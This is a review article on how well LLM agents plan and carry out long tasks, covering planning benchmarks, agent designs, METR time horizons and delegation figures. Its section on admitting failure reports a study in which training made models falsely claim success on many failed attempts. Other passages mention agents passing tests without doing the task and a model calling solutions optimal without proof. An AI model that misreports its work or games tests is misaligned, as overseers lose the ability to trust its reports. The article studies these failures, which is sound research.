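Several of the valid plans in the study by Corrêa and colleagues have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps for the elevator problem. To complete 200 steps without an error half the time, a model needs an error rate of at most about 0.35% per step. This is far below the rates of 2% and more that Guo and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o, so their "deterministic horizon" of at most 31 steps doesn't hold for transformers in general.

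However, a long plan may not require the model to keep track of much. An elevator that fetches passengers one at a time repeats four actions (travel, let someone in, travel, let them out), and the model only has to remember where the elevator is and who is still waiting. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the towers, which takes many steps but little foresight. The long plans show that models can carry out a simple procedure very reliably. The Sokoban results better indicate how well models cope when each action changes what is possible later, and in Sokoban they remain behind the classical planners.

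*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Sukai Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division in smaller models, with up to 27 billion parameters. The models were given 1,040 questions about parts of planning. Some questions are about a single step, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. Others are about all possible plans. In the three-block puzzle, for example, the hand must hold B at some point in every plan, so "the hand is holding B" is called a landmark.

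The best statistical fit to the pattern of right and wrong answers had two separate abilities. One showed mostly in questions about single steps, the other mostly in questions about landmarks and about which facts and actions are reachable. The chance of a right answer is the product of the two, so a model with a 90% chance on one and a 30% chance on the other succeeds only 27% of the time. Increasing model size and using chain of thought improved the first ability but barely changed the second. Files for tracking visited states and dead ends raised overall accuracy above that of chain of thought in only one of eight models.

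These models are much weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one type of reachability question was far harder than everything else, which may exaggerate the plateau. Still, the result suggests one reason models can write long plans but struggle with Sokoban, where a planner has to judge after each push whether the goal is still reachable.

### Finding the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they write that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be optimal. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, reached a more favorable conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro, using a special kind of block puzzle. The goal is to build one tower from blocks buried in different stacks, with the tower's bottom block already at the bottom of its own stack. If $d_j$ is the number of blocks on top of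 the $j$-th of $k$ goal blocks, the shortest plan has

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} 2d_j+2(k-1)$$

actions. Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does placing each goal block after the first. With two goal blocks, one under seven blocks and the other under three, the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

Gemini found optimal plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks. Beyond about 25 goal blocks, the planner LAMA either failed or produced plans with more and more unnecessary steps. A planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved none of the tasks within its 60-second limit. Gemini could also solve versions that described the stacks as an abstract graph, but it began to fail at smaller task sizes than with the original descriptions.

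Bohnet and colleagues describe this as "near-perfect precision", but their figures are less impressive. Gemini solved about 58% of the tasks in this series, and only 21% optimally. When each stack held two goal blocks, it solved about 58%, but 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary. The simpler tasks also don't require a search, since clearing each goal block and stacking them in order always gives a shortest plan. A short program could do this, whereas the general-purpose planners had to find the method themselves. The study therefore shows that Gemini can recognize and apply an efficient method, but doesn't show that it is better at optimal planning in general.

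Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, across tasks of very different sizes. This steady rate also suggests that it was following a procedure and seldom tried and discarded alternatives. Gemini failed most often when its chains of thought were longest, and Bohnet and colleagues suspect that these tasks needed more reasoning than the model could produce.

### Scheduling satellites

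A PDDL task lists every rule that matters, but in practical scheduling a planner may first have to work out which physical limits matter. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AstroReason-Bench*, tested six agents on five kinds of space-mission planning, with five cases of each kind. Four of the kinds used a simulator with limits on satellites' power, data storage and turning speed. The agents could query the simulator, write their own programs and work for up to two hours per case.

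| Task | Measure | Best conventional method | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing antennas among missions | Unmet requests, from 0 to 1 (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.53, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Revisiting targets | Average gap between observations (lower is better) | 13.65 hours | 18.83 hours, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Photographing regions | Area covered | 3% | 11%, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Taking stereo images | Targets with a valid pair of images | 0% | 18%, Qwen3 Coder |
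| Relaying signals | Time with a connection | 0% | 7%, Kat Coder Pro |

The agents did clearly worse than the conventional methods on the first two tasks, which reward systematic search through many combinations. On the antenna task, every agent left at least one mission without any antenna time. The agents beat the conventional methods on the other three tasks, but their scores were still very low, and the conventional methods were simple, untuned programs that ran for about 20 minutes. The specialized optimizer that set the best antenna score in earlier work ran for about 20 hours. Wang and colleagues mostly chose cheaper models and expect stronger ones to do better. With only five cases per task, small differences between agents are weak evidence that one is better than another.

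Many failures began before the model scheduled anything. To photograph a region, a satellite sweeps along a strip of ground, so the strips should follow its path. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 laid out its strips without looking up where the satellites would fly and covered none of the region. When given a separate planning phase and a hint to think about how to divide the region, it worked out from general knowledge that the strips should run roughly north to south and covered 8% of it. It still didn't look up the actual paths, although it had a tool for this.

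On the relay task, most agents looked for one satellite that both ground stations could see at the same time. The stations were usually so far apart that the curve of the Earth made this impossible. DeepSeek V3.2 found no such satellite and concluded that the task couldn't be done. Only Kat Coder Pro passed the signal from satellite to satellite, and it succeeded in two of its five cases.

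## How do agents turn reasoning into plans and revise them?

Most agents, like the satellite schedulers, have to find out facts that a PDDL task would list. Their actions can also fail, and their goals may be vague.

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that makes customers with two 10% coupons pay the wrong total. The bug report doesn't give the right total or identify which of the shop's many files calculates the price. A 100-euro order costs 81 euros because the program takes the second discount off the reduced price. The right total might be 80 euros (both discounts off the full price) or 90 euros (one coupon per order). A test may time out, or the agent may discover something halfway through that makes its plan useless. The agent can undo an edit to a file, but not a corrected invoice that it has emailed to a customer.

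An underspecified goal can be enough to make a model perform much worse. Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on writing database queries. The models averaged 74.3% when the user gave the whole request in one message and 33.3% when the user spread it over several. One reason is that models make assumptions early and then build on them. Rewriting the models' instructions based on feedback from practice conversations raised the lower average to 47.7%, still far below the average for complete requests.

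### One step at a time

The simplest design has no separate plan. The agent writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and then thinks again. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced this loop, treating a thought as an extra kind of action that changes only the text the model reads next. On the coupon bug, it might go like this:

| Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
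| I need to know the right total | Search the documentation for "coupon" | Discounts should add up, so 80 is right |
| A test would confirm the bug | Price a 100-euro order with two coupons | 81 |
| The second discount uses the reduced price | Edit the pricing function | The order now costs 80 |
| Other code may use this function | Run all existing tests | A refund test fails |

Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM with a few worked examples of the ReAct loop. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, PaLM solved 71% with the best of six ReAct prompts and 57% on average across the six, compared with 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. On WebShop, adding thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%.

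It is less clear that reasoning between actions caused these gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could hurt performance. This sensitivity matters less for current agents, which reason between actions without needing such examples.

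The loop takes a lot of computation because the model's input grows with each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 1.3 million input tokens over a 50-step run, although software can reuse some of the computation. The loop can also get stuck. When Yao and colleagues read failed attempts at HotpotQA questions, 47% had reasoning errors, a category that includes repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23%, searches returned nothing useful. Because the agent chooses only its next action, it could also fix the pricing function and stop without running the refund tests.

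### Writing the plan first

An agent can instead write a full plan and then carry it out. For a bug, the usual plan is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. Planning first takes an extra model call, but it lets a person object before the agent does anything irreversible. However, the plan rests on what the agent knew at the start, so a plan to patch the pricing function won't include a step for refunds if the agent didn't yet know they needed attention.

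Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested the value of that standard plan in 21,120 bug-fixing runs with four models. Every model fixed fewer bugs without the plan in its instructions. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, since they followed much of the same workflow anyway. It was larger for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which tended to go straight from reading code to editing it. Reminding the agents of the plan every five steps improved all four models' results.

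A plan can also keep a model from fixing a bug. After allowing for chance, Liu and colleagues found between 4 and 16 bugs per model that the model fixed only without the plan. In these cases, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test for the bug, and the model then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Overall, models did worse with a plan that lacked the reproduction or validation step than with no plan. Some of that drop had little to do with planning, because DeepSeek-R1 began to write tool calls in the wrong format.

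People wrote the plan in that study, but in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote their own. Some agents only had the plan in their prompt while they ran a ReAct loop. For others, a program enforced the plan by controlling what the model worked on next. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

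| Design | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no plan | 38.4 | 17.9 | 12.7 |
| ReAct, plan in the prompt | 36.0 | 22.3 | 12.6 |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 37.2 | 30.3 | 24.7 |
| Plan revised after each step | 39.5 | 23.9 | 17.0 |
| Subgoals handed to separate workers | 44.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| Several plans carried out, best result kept | 40.0 | 29.6 | 21.1 |

Putting the plan in the prompt helped only Qwen. One reason may be that the agents rarely stuck to it, carrying out all the steps in order in only 12 to 25% of runs. This measure is strict and also noisy, because on ALFWorld two human annotators often disagreed about whether an agent had followed its plan.

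Dividing the task into subgoals worked best for all three models. This method also uses extra model calls to divide the work and combine the results, so the improvement may not come entirely from the plan. On ALFWorld, a model judge's rating of a plan barely predicted success on the task, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.18.

### Revising the plan

After the refund test fails, a sensible agent would change its plan, perhaps by giving refunds their own function. To do this, it has to recognize that the failure is a reason to change the plan. If the test had only timed out, the agent should keep the plan and run the test again. Each revision also takes another model call and may replace a good plan with a worse one.

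This may be why Qwen and Gemma scored 6 to 8 points lower in the table when they revised the plan after every step than when they kept it fixed. On ALFWorld, all three models scored 4 to 11 points higher when they revised the plan. This is probably because an agent in an unfamiliar house can't know where the keys are until it looks, so its first plan is often wrong, whereas roughly the same four steps suit most bugs.

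Agents also need accurate feedback to revise their plans well. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) describes agents that write programs for graphics chips over several rounds. Adding a separate planning step lowered performance when the planner had no feedback from earlier rounds and raised it when the planner had that feedback, mostly for weaker models. Misleading feedback lowered performance for every model tested.

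An alternative is to carry out several plans and keep the best result. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek's success rate from 44.0% with plain ReAct to 91.8%. Oota and colleagues acknowledge that much of the benefit comes from having several tries. When they gave the subgoal design three retries, it reached 96.3%. Carrying out several plans, like Reflexion and R3L, works only where the agent can start over.

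### Small errors over many steps

If every step must succeed and each has a 99% chance, the chance of completing 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If the agent catches and repairs nine in ten errors, only 0.1% of steps end in a lasting error, and the chance rises to $0.999^{100}$, or 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around. With success rate $p$ per step, the number of steps that an agent completes with probability $s$ is about

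$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, an agent has even odds of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps, so catching nine in ten errors makes the feasible task ten times as long.

That assumes repairs never do harm. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability $e$, the agent repairs a fraction $c$ of the errors, and its checking spoils a fraction $b$ of the steps that were right. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then

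$$\big(1-e(1-c)-(1-e)\,b\big)^n.$$

| 100 steps with a 1% error rate | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No repairs | 37% |
| Nine in ten errors repaired, no harm done | 90% |
| The same, but checking spoils 0.5% of right steps | 55% |
| The same, but checking spoils 1% of right steps | 33% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors is still better off not checking its steps if checking makes more than about 0.9% of its correct steps wrong. Revising answers involves the same trade-off, but here it applies at every step.

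The calculation also assumes that every step is essential, which is too pessimistic, since opening the wrong file wastes time but doesn't ruin the fix. It further assumes that the agent repairs an error before it has consequences, and that errors are independent and equally likely at every step of every task. If half of all tasks were free of errors and the other half had a 2% error rate per step, the average would still be 1%, but agents would complete 57% of the tasks without any repairs.

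Errors can also cause more errors within a run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, so it had nothing to plan. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. Planting wrong totals in the conversation made later turns less accurate, even in models with over 200 billion parameters. Telling models to verify their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

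With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier totals were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue the pattern in the text. But the set-up removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned. An agent fixing a bug has to build on its earlier work, so it may not be protected from its earlier errors in the same way.

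### Learning from whole attempts

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast training on single answers with training an agent, which acts over $T$ turns and learns to maximize

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at turn $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action, $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Answering a question is the special case with $T=1$. The agent observes only part of $s_t$, so researchers call this a partially observable decision process. In the shop, for example, the state includes every file, but the agent has seen only those it opened.

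According to the survey, reinforcement learning can improve planning in two ways. It can train a separate scoring function that guides a search through actions the model proposes, leaving the model unchanged. It can also train the model directly on the results of its attempts, so that better plans become more likely.

In both cases it is hard to tell which actions led to the result. Suppose the agent finds the right file at turn 3 and breaks the refund code at turn 40. The attempt fails, and ordinary GRPO makes every action in it less likely, including the correct one at turn 3. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this problem, reports that agents' attempts often run for 10 to 100 turns or more, with a single reward at the end.

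The cleanest way to tell whether an action helped is to return to the turn where the agent took it, try a different action and compare the outcomes. This takes a lot of computation, and many environments can't be restored exactly. Records of past attempts can't always replace this comparison. Zhang proves that when part of the state is hidden, the text, actions and rewards alone may not be enough to determine whether an action helped or hurt.

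Methods that need less computation look for patterns across attempts. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to answer hard questions by searching a collection of documents. When an agent's context fills up, it writes a summary and cites the turns that mattered. Training then compares similar cited turns across several attempts at the same question. A search gets extra credit if it is cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones, and an extra penalty if it is cited in at least two failed attempts and no successful ones. The table shows the percentage of 83 test questions answered correctly.

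| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO, another method with credit by turn | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| Summaries, equal credit for all turns | 32.1 | 36.9 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6 | 47.0 |
| Self-Credit without the extra penalty | 26.5 | 34.9 |

Part of Self-Credit's gain over GRPO comes from the summaries. The fairer comparison is with training that uses summaries and equal credit, which Self-Credit beats by 8.5 and 10.1 points, or seven to eight questions. Without the extra penalty, both models did worse with uneven credit than with equal credit. Yin and colleagues observed that the smaller model then searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer.

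### Does planning need its own component?

Many developers train agents on the outcome of whole tasks and expect planning to emerge in the chain of thought. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue that this is wasteful because nothing controls when the model plans or how far ahead, and its reasoning grows longer without necessarily getting better. They trained models to decide at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or act without one. A plan lists proposed actions and the state the model expects after each one. The model writes both the decision and the plan in its chain of thought, using a format it learns in training rather than a separate planning program.

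In their main test, Deng and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model with this planning format and the ordinary Qwen3-8B the same 400 steps of reinforcement learning. The planning model scored 56.2%, compared with 47.6% for the ordinary one, and used 34.1% fewer reasoning tokens. But the planning model had first trained on examples produced with a stronger model, o4-mini, and the ordinary one apparently had not. When the researchers compared training examples from o4-mini with and without the format, the format added only 1.2 to 3.5 points.

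The effect was also small in their 30-billion-parameter model. The table shows how versions of that model performed before reinforcement learning, averaged over 11 benchmarks in math, science, data analysis and web search.

| Training examples | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning and structured plans | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| Plans as unstructured text | 65.2% | 4,602 |
| No option to skip planning | 65.2% | 5,451 |
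| The teacher model's original reasoning | 65.3% | 3,844 |
| Structured plans without free-form reasoning | 46.8% | 1,188 |

Removing the free-form reasoning lowered the score by almost 20 points, while removing the plan's structure lowered it by 1.4, which could be chance with 990 runs per version. Before reinforcement learning, the full version also used 28% more tokens than the one trained on the teacher's original reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the full version's score to 72.8%, and its plans extended 22.8% further ahead, though it planned only slightly more often. Deng and colleagues don't report results from applying the same reinforcement learning to the version trained on the teacher's original reasoning, which would be the best comparison for settling the dispute.

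Explicit plans seem to help most when the model is weak. In Oota and colleagues' study, enforced subgoals added 15 to 16 points for the two models that fixed the fewest bugs without a plan and 6 points for the strongest. The graphics-chip agents showed a similar pattern. Agents can also get good results without a prescribed format. MiroThinker-v1.5-30B, an agent trained with unconstrained reasoning, averaged 74.2% across all 11 benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for the planning model of the same size, but it used about twice as many reasoning tokens.

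## Do current agents plan well enough for long tasks?

An agent that finishes a long task has planned well enough for it, whether or not it wrote a plan down. The best-known measurements are therefore based on finished tasks, not on plans. By that standard, agents are improving fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, puts the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

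### Measuring tasks in human hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is measured, using tasks that a program can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Agents then attempt each task six times.

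METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, which one can write as

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 16 hours and $\beta$ is 0.8, the curve predicts 75% success on four-hour tasks and 25% on 64-hour tasks.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. METR would count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of what the agent has already tried. Success on such a task is decent evidence that an agent can revise its approach, though it's also evidence of coding skill.

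The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. In the suite METR (2026) released in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update adds much longer tasks, so the 27-hour figure doesn't rest on the old suite alone.

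Time horizon estimates also depend on how the data are analyzed. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon would become 12 or 62 hours.

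Multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the later growth in time horizons more impressive than the earlier growth.

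### What half the time means

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent has even odds on every task, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fall in between. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

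If every task were a coin flip, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, not two-thirds. So most failures would recur on another attempt, probably because the agent lacks a skill or keeps choosing the same wrong approach. This limits the value of retrying. If the tasks with mixed results are coin flips, and a checker picks out the successes, three attempts per task would raise GPT-5's success rate from 50% to about 62%, and no number of attempts would raise it above 67%.

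Horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figure of 25 minutes for GPT-5 at 80% success. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, before the March correction, were 14.5 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. The last three rows of the table extend the logistic curve through the two Opus 4.6 estimates.

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
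|---|---|---|
| 50% (METR) | 2 h 17 min | 14 h 30 min |
| 80% (METR) | 25 min | 1 h 3 min |
| 90% (extended) | 9 min | 14 min |
| 95% (extended) | 4 min | 3 min |
| 99% (extended) | 29 s | 9 s |

The extended figures for 95% and 99% aren't believable, because they imply that the stronger model is less reliable than the weaker one on very short tasks. They mainly show why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more short tasks, with almost no faulty ones among them. METR (2026) explains that if broken tasks cap benchmark scores at 98%, every model's 99% horizon is zero.

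METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 fit that pattern poorly, because Opus 4.6's horizon was about six times GPT-5's at 50% reliability but only two and a half times at 80%. However, Opus 4.6's confidence intervals are so wide that these two models are not enough to tell whether the pace differs.

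### The tasks that researchers hand over

Benchmark tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, but real tasks often depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents finished research tasks assigned by OpenAI staff without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures by task length.

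| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement is large, but the mix of tasks changed over the period. The improvement may have come from better models, from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, or from both.

Success rates also varied widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also highlights this contrast. Both are technical jobs at the same company, so "software" is too broad a category for deciding what to delegate.

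OpenAI had published an earlier report in September under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). For that report, OpenAI used another agent to classify whether each task succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so a success in that count was often partly the work of the person who intervened.

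These results can be compared with METR's by fitting a logistic curve through the two October figures, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint. The curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This is a rough calculation from two points, but a critic of the benchmarks reaches a similar result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's internal data with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks. Naam's ratios imply an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. The benchmark-based estimate for the same models is 33 times as long, or between six and seven hours.

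Naam's conclusion that the charts are badly misleading about current capabilities goes too far if it means that the benchmark results are false. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate are impossible as stated, whatever their length. An agent would then have to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon could be very short even if it were excellent at feasible tasks. Researchers may also delegate harder work as agents improve. But real work includes impossible and badly described tasks too, so OpenAI's figures are the better guide for deciding whether to leave an agent alone with it, even though they come from a single company and rely on an automatic classifier.

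### Work without a clear score

Some of METR's new tests require judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then graded. Newsroom America, summarizing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. An evaluation can presumably be borderline acceptable and still not be one that a researcher would use.

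Some evidence points the other way. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers complained about agents' judgment and "AI slop", and they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. These researchers work with the agent every day, but their account of its useful ideas doesn't test whether it could have run the project.

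Outside software and research, results depend heavily on the task. METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In tests by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5.2 failed about one in five simulated customer service tasks even when its tools worked. Stronger models have come out since, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

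### Bad plans, slips and missed failures

An agent may fail a task because it planned badly, made a mistake while carrying out a good plan, lacked information or didn't notice that something had failed. Success rates alone don't distinguish between these causes.

The clearest cases of bad planning come from tasks where the agent has to work out what matters. In the satellite-scheduling tests, some agents tried to relay a signal through a single satellite, and better execution wouldn't have helped them. The evaluation designs that METR's researchers didn't find useful may be similar, since designing an evaluation mostly means deciding what to test. GPT-5 also tended to fail the same tasks on every attempt, which suggests wrong approaches or missing skills.

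Execution still matters. A 25% success rate on code that serves models is hard to blame on planning alone, because that code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast. Some errors also persist despite instructions. In Cheng and colleagues' optimization tests, one model kept calling solutions optimal without proof.

Missing context probably explains much of the gap between benchmarks and real work. The people and agents in METR's tests don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee might finish the same job much sooner. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. An agent might pass every test and still deliver code that a colleague couldn't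 use, probably because its plan covered only what the tests measured.

Rathnayake (2026) reviewed agents in six fields, including software engineering, healthcare and finance, and found that in all of them agents often carry out tasks competently but struggle to decide when to pause, change strategy or involve a person. A review like this can't measure how often each failure happens. The finding is consistent with OpenAI's September figures, in which people had to step in on most of the longer tasks that succeeded, though the figures don't show whether the agents had asked for help.

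### Does the agent admit that it failed?

An agent that admits failure is much less dangerous than one that falsely reports success. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the result, not the agent's report of it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested how such training affects honest reporting. They started with small models that had learned to admit failed attempts, then applied 300 steps of GRPO that rewarded only correct solutions. The main task was the number puzzle Countdown.

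They repeated the training many times. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the runs.

| Model | What differed between runs | Runs | Problems solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Random seed | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Only how the computer rounded numbers | 6 | 33–46% | 19–85% |
| OLMo-2-1B | Random seed | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Random seed | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

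Two copies of a model can therefore solve about the same number of problems while one reports most of its failures and the other leaves most of its failures unreported. The largest model is a weaker example because its ability also varied a lot. It had also learned to report failures through its prompt, not through earlier training.

On average, training reduced honesty only slightly in the main experiment. The models admitted 68% of their failures before training and 63% after. Half of the 20 runs ended above the starting rate, but nobody could have predicted which ones. The models falsely claimed success in 9 to 28% of their failures, depending on the run. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the range was 2 to 59%.

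A model may notice a mistake without reporting it, because noticing and reporting are separate steps and training can disrupt either one. Feng and colleagues paused the small model after its answer and inserted a message saying that a verifier had found the attempt incorrect, but its reports became no more consistent. Inserting a paragraph break made them more consistent, because the model had learned to write its admissions of failure after one.

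The spread narrowed when the researchers penalized the model for drifting from its starting behavior, applying the penalty only to failed answers that were properly formatted. With this penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved fewer problems, while the 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly more.

These were small models solving puzzles, and a commercial agent goes through much more varied training, some of it probably aimed at honesty. The result is still a good reason to test each new version's reports directly, because a version that matches its predecessor on every benchmark could be much worse at reporting its own failures.

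### When to leave an agent alone

Whether an agent is good enough depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ hours, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and an unnoticed failure costs $L$ hours, including the time to redo the work. Leaving the agent alone saves time on average if

$$L<\frac{T}{1-p}.$$

For a three-hour task, an agent with a 46% success rate is worth leaving alone only if a failure would waste less than about 5.6 hours. At a 79% success rate the limit is 14 hours, and at 99% it is 300. Current agents can therefore work unattended where mistakes waste little time or soon become obvious, such as in a first search through documents or a rough prototype. They can also watch a training run if someone would notice a missed fault within hours, but not if the fault could ruin weeks of training.

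A reliable check can make delegation worthwhile even when the agent often fails. Suppose a person would need time $T$ to do the task, checking the agent's work takes a fraction $v$ of that time, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. If the person redoes every failure, the total is $vT+(1-p)T$, so delegation saves time whenever $v<p$. With a 46% success rate, the check on a three-hour task can take up to about 83 minutes. An automatic check takes almost no human time, so it can make delegation worthwhile even at a 25% success rate. Current agents are therefore best suited to tasks with automatic checks, such as code with thorough tests, optimization problems with a measurable score, formal proofs, and plans with written rules.

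A checker has to cover what matters. METR's reviewers read suspicious runs by hand because agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task as intended. Written arguments also need careful checking. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error that nobody had caught.

A person should review an agent's plan when the goal is vague, when it takes a long time to tell whether the work succeeded, or when a mistake is hard to undo. Open-ended research meets the first two conditions, and the evidence on agents' judgment there is still poor. OpenAI's staff already seem to divide the work this way. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities. Reading a plan is also more practical than reading everything that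 follows from it. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, leaving each researcher about 46 hours of activity to supervise.

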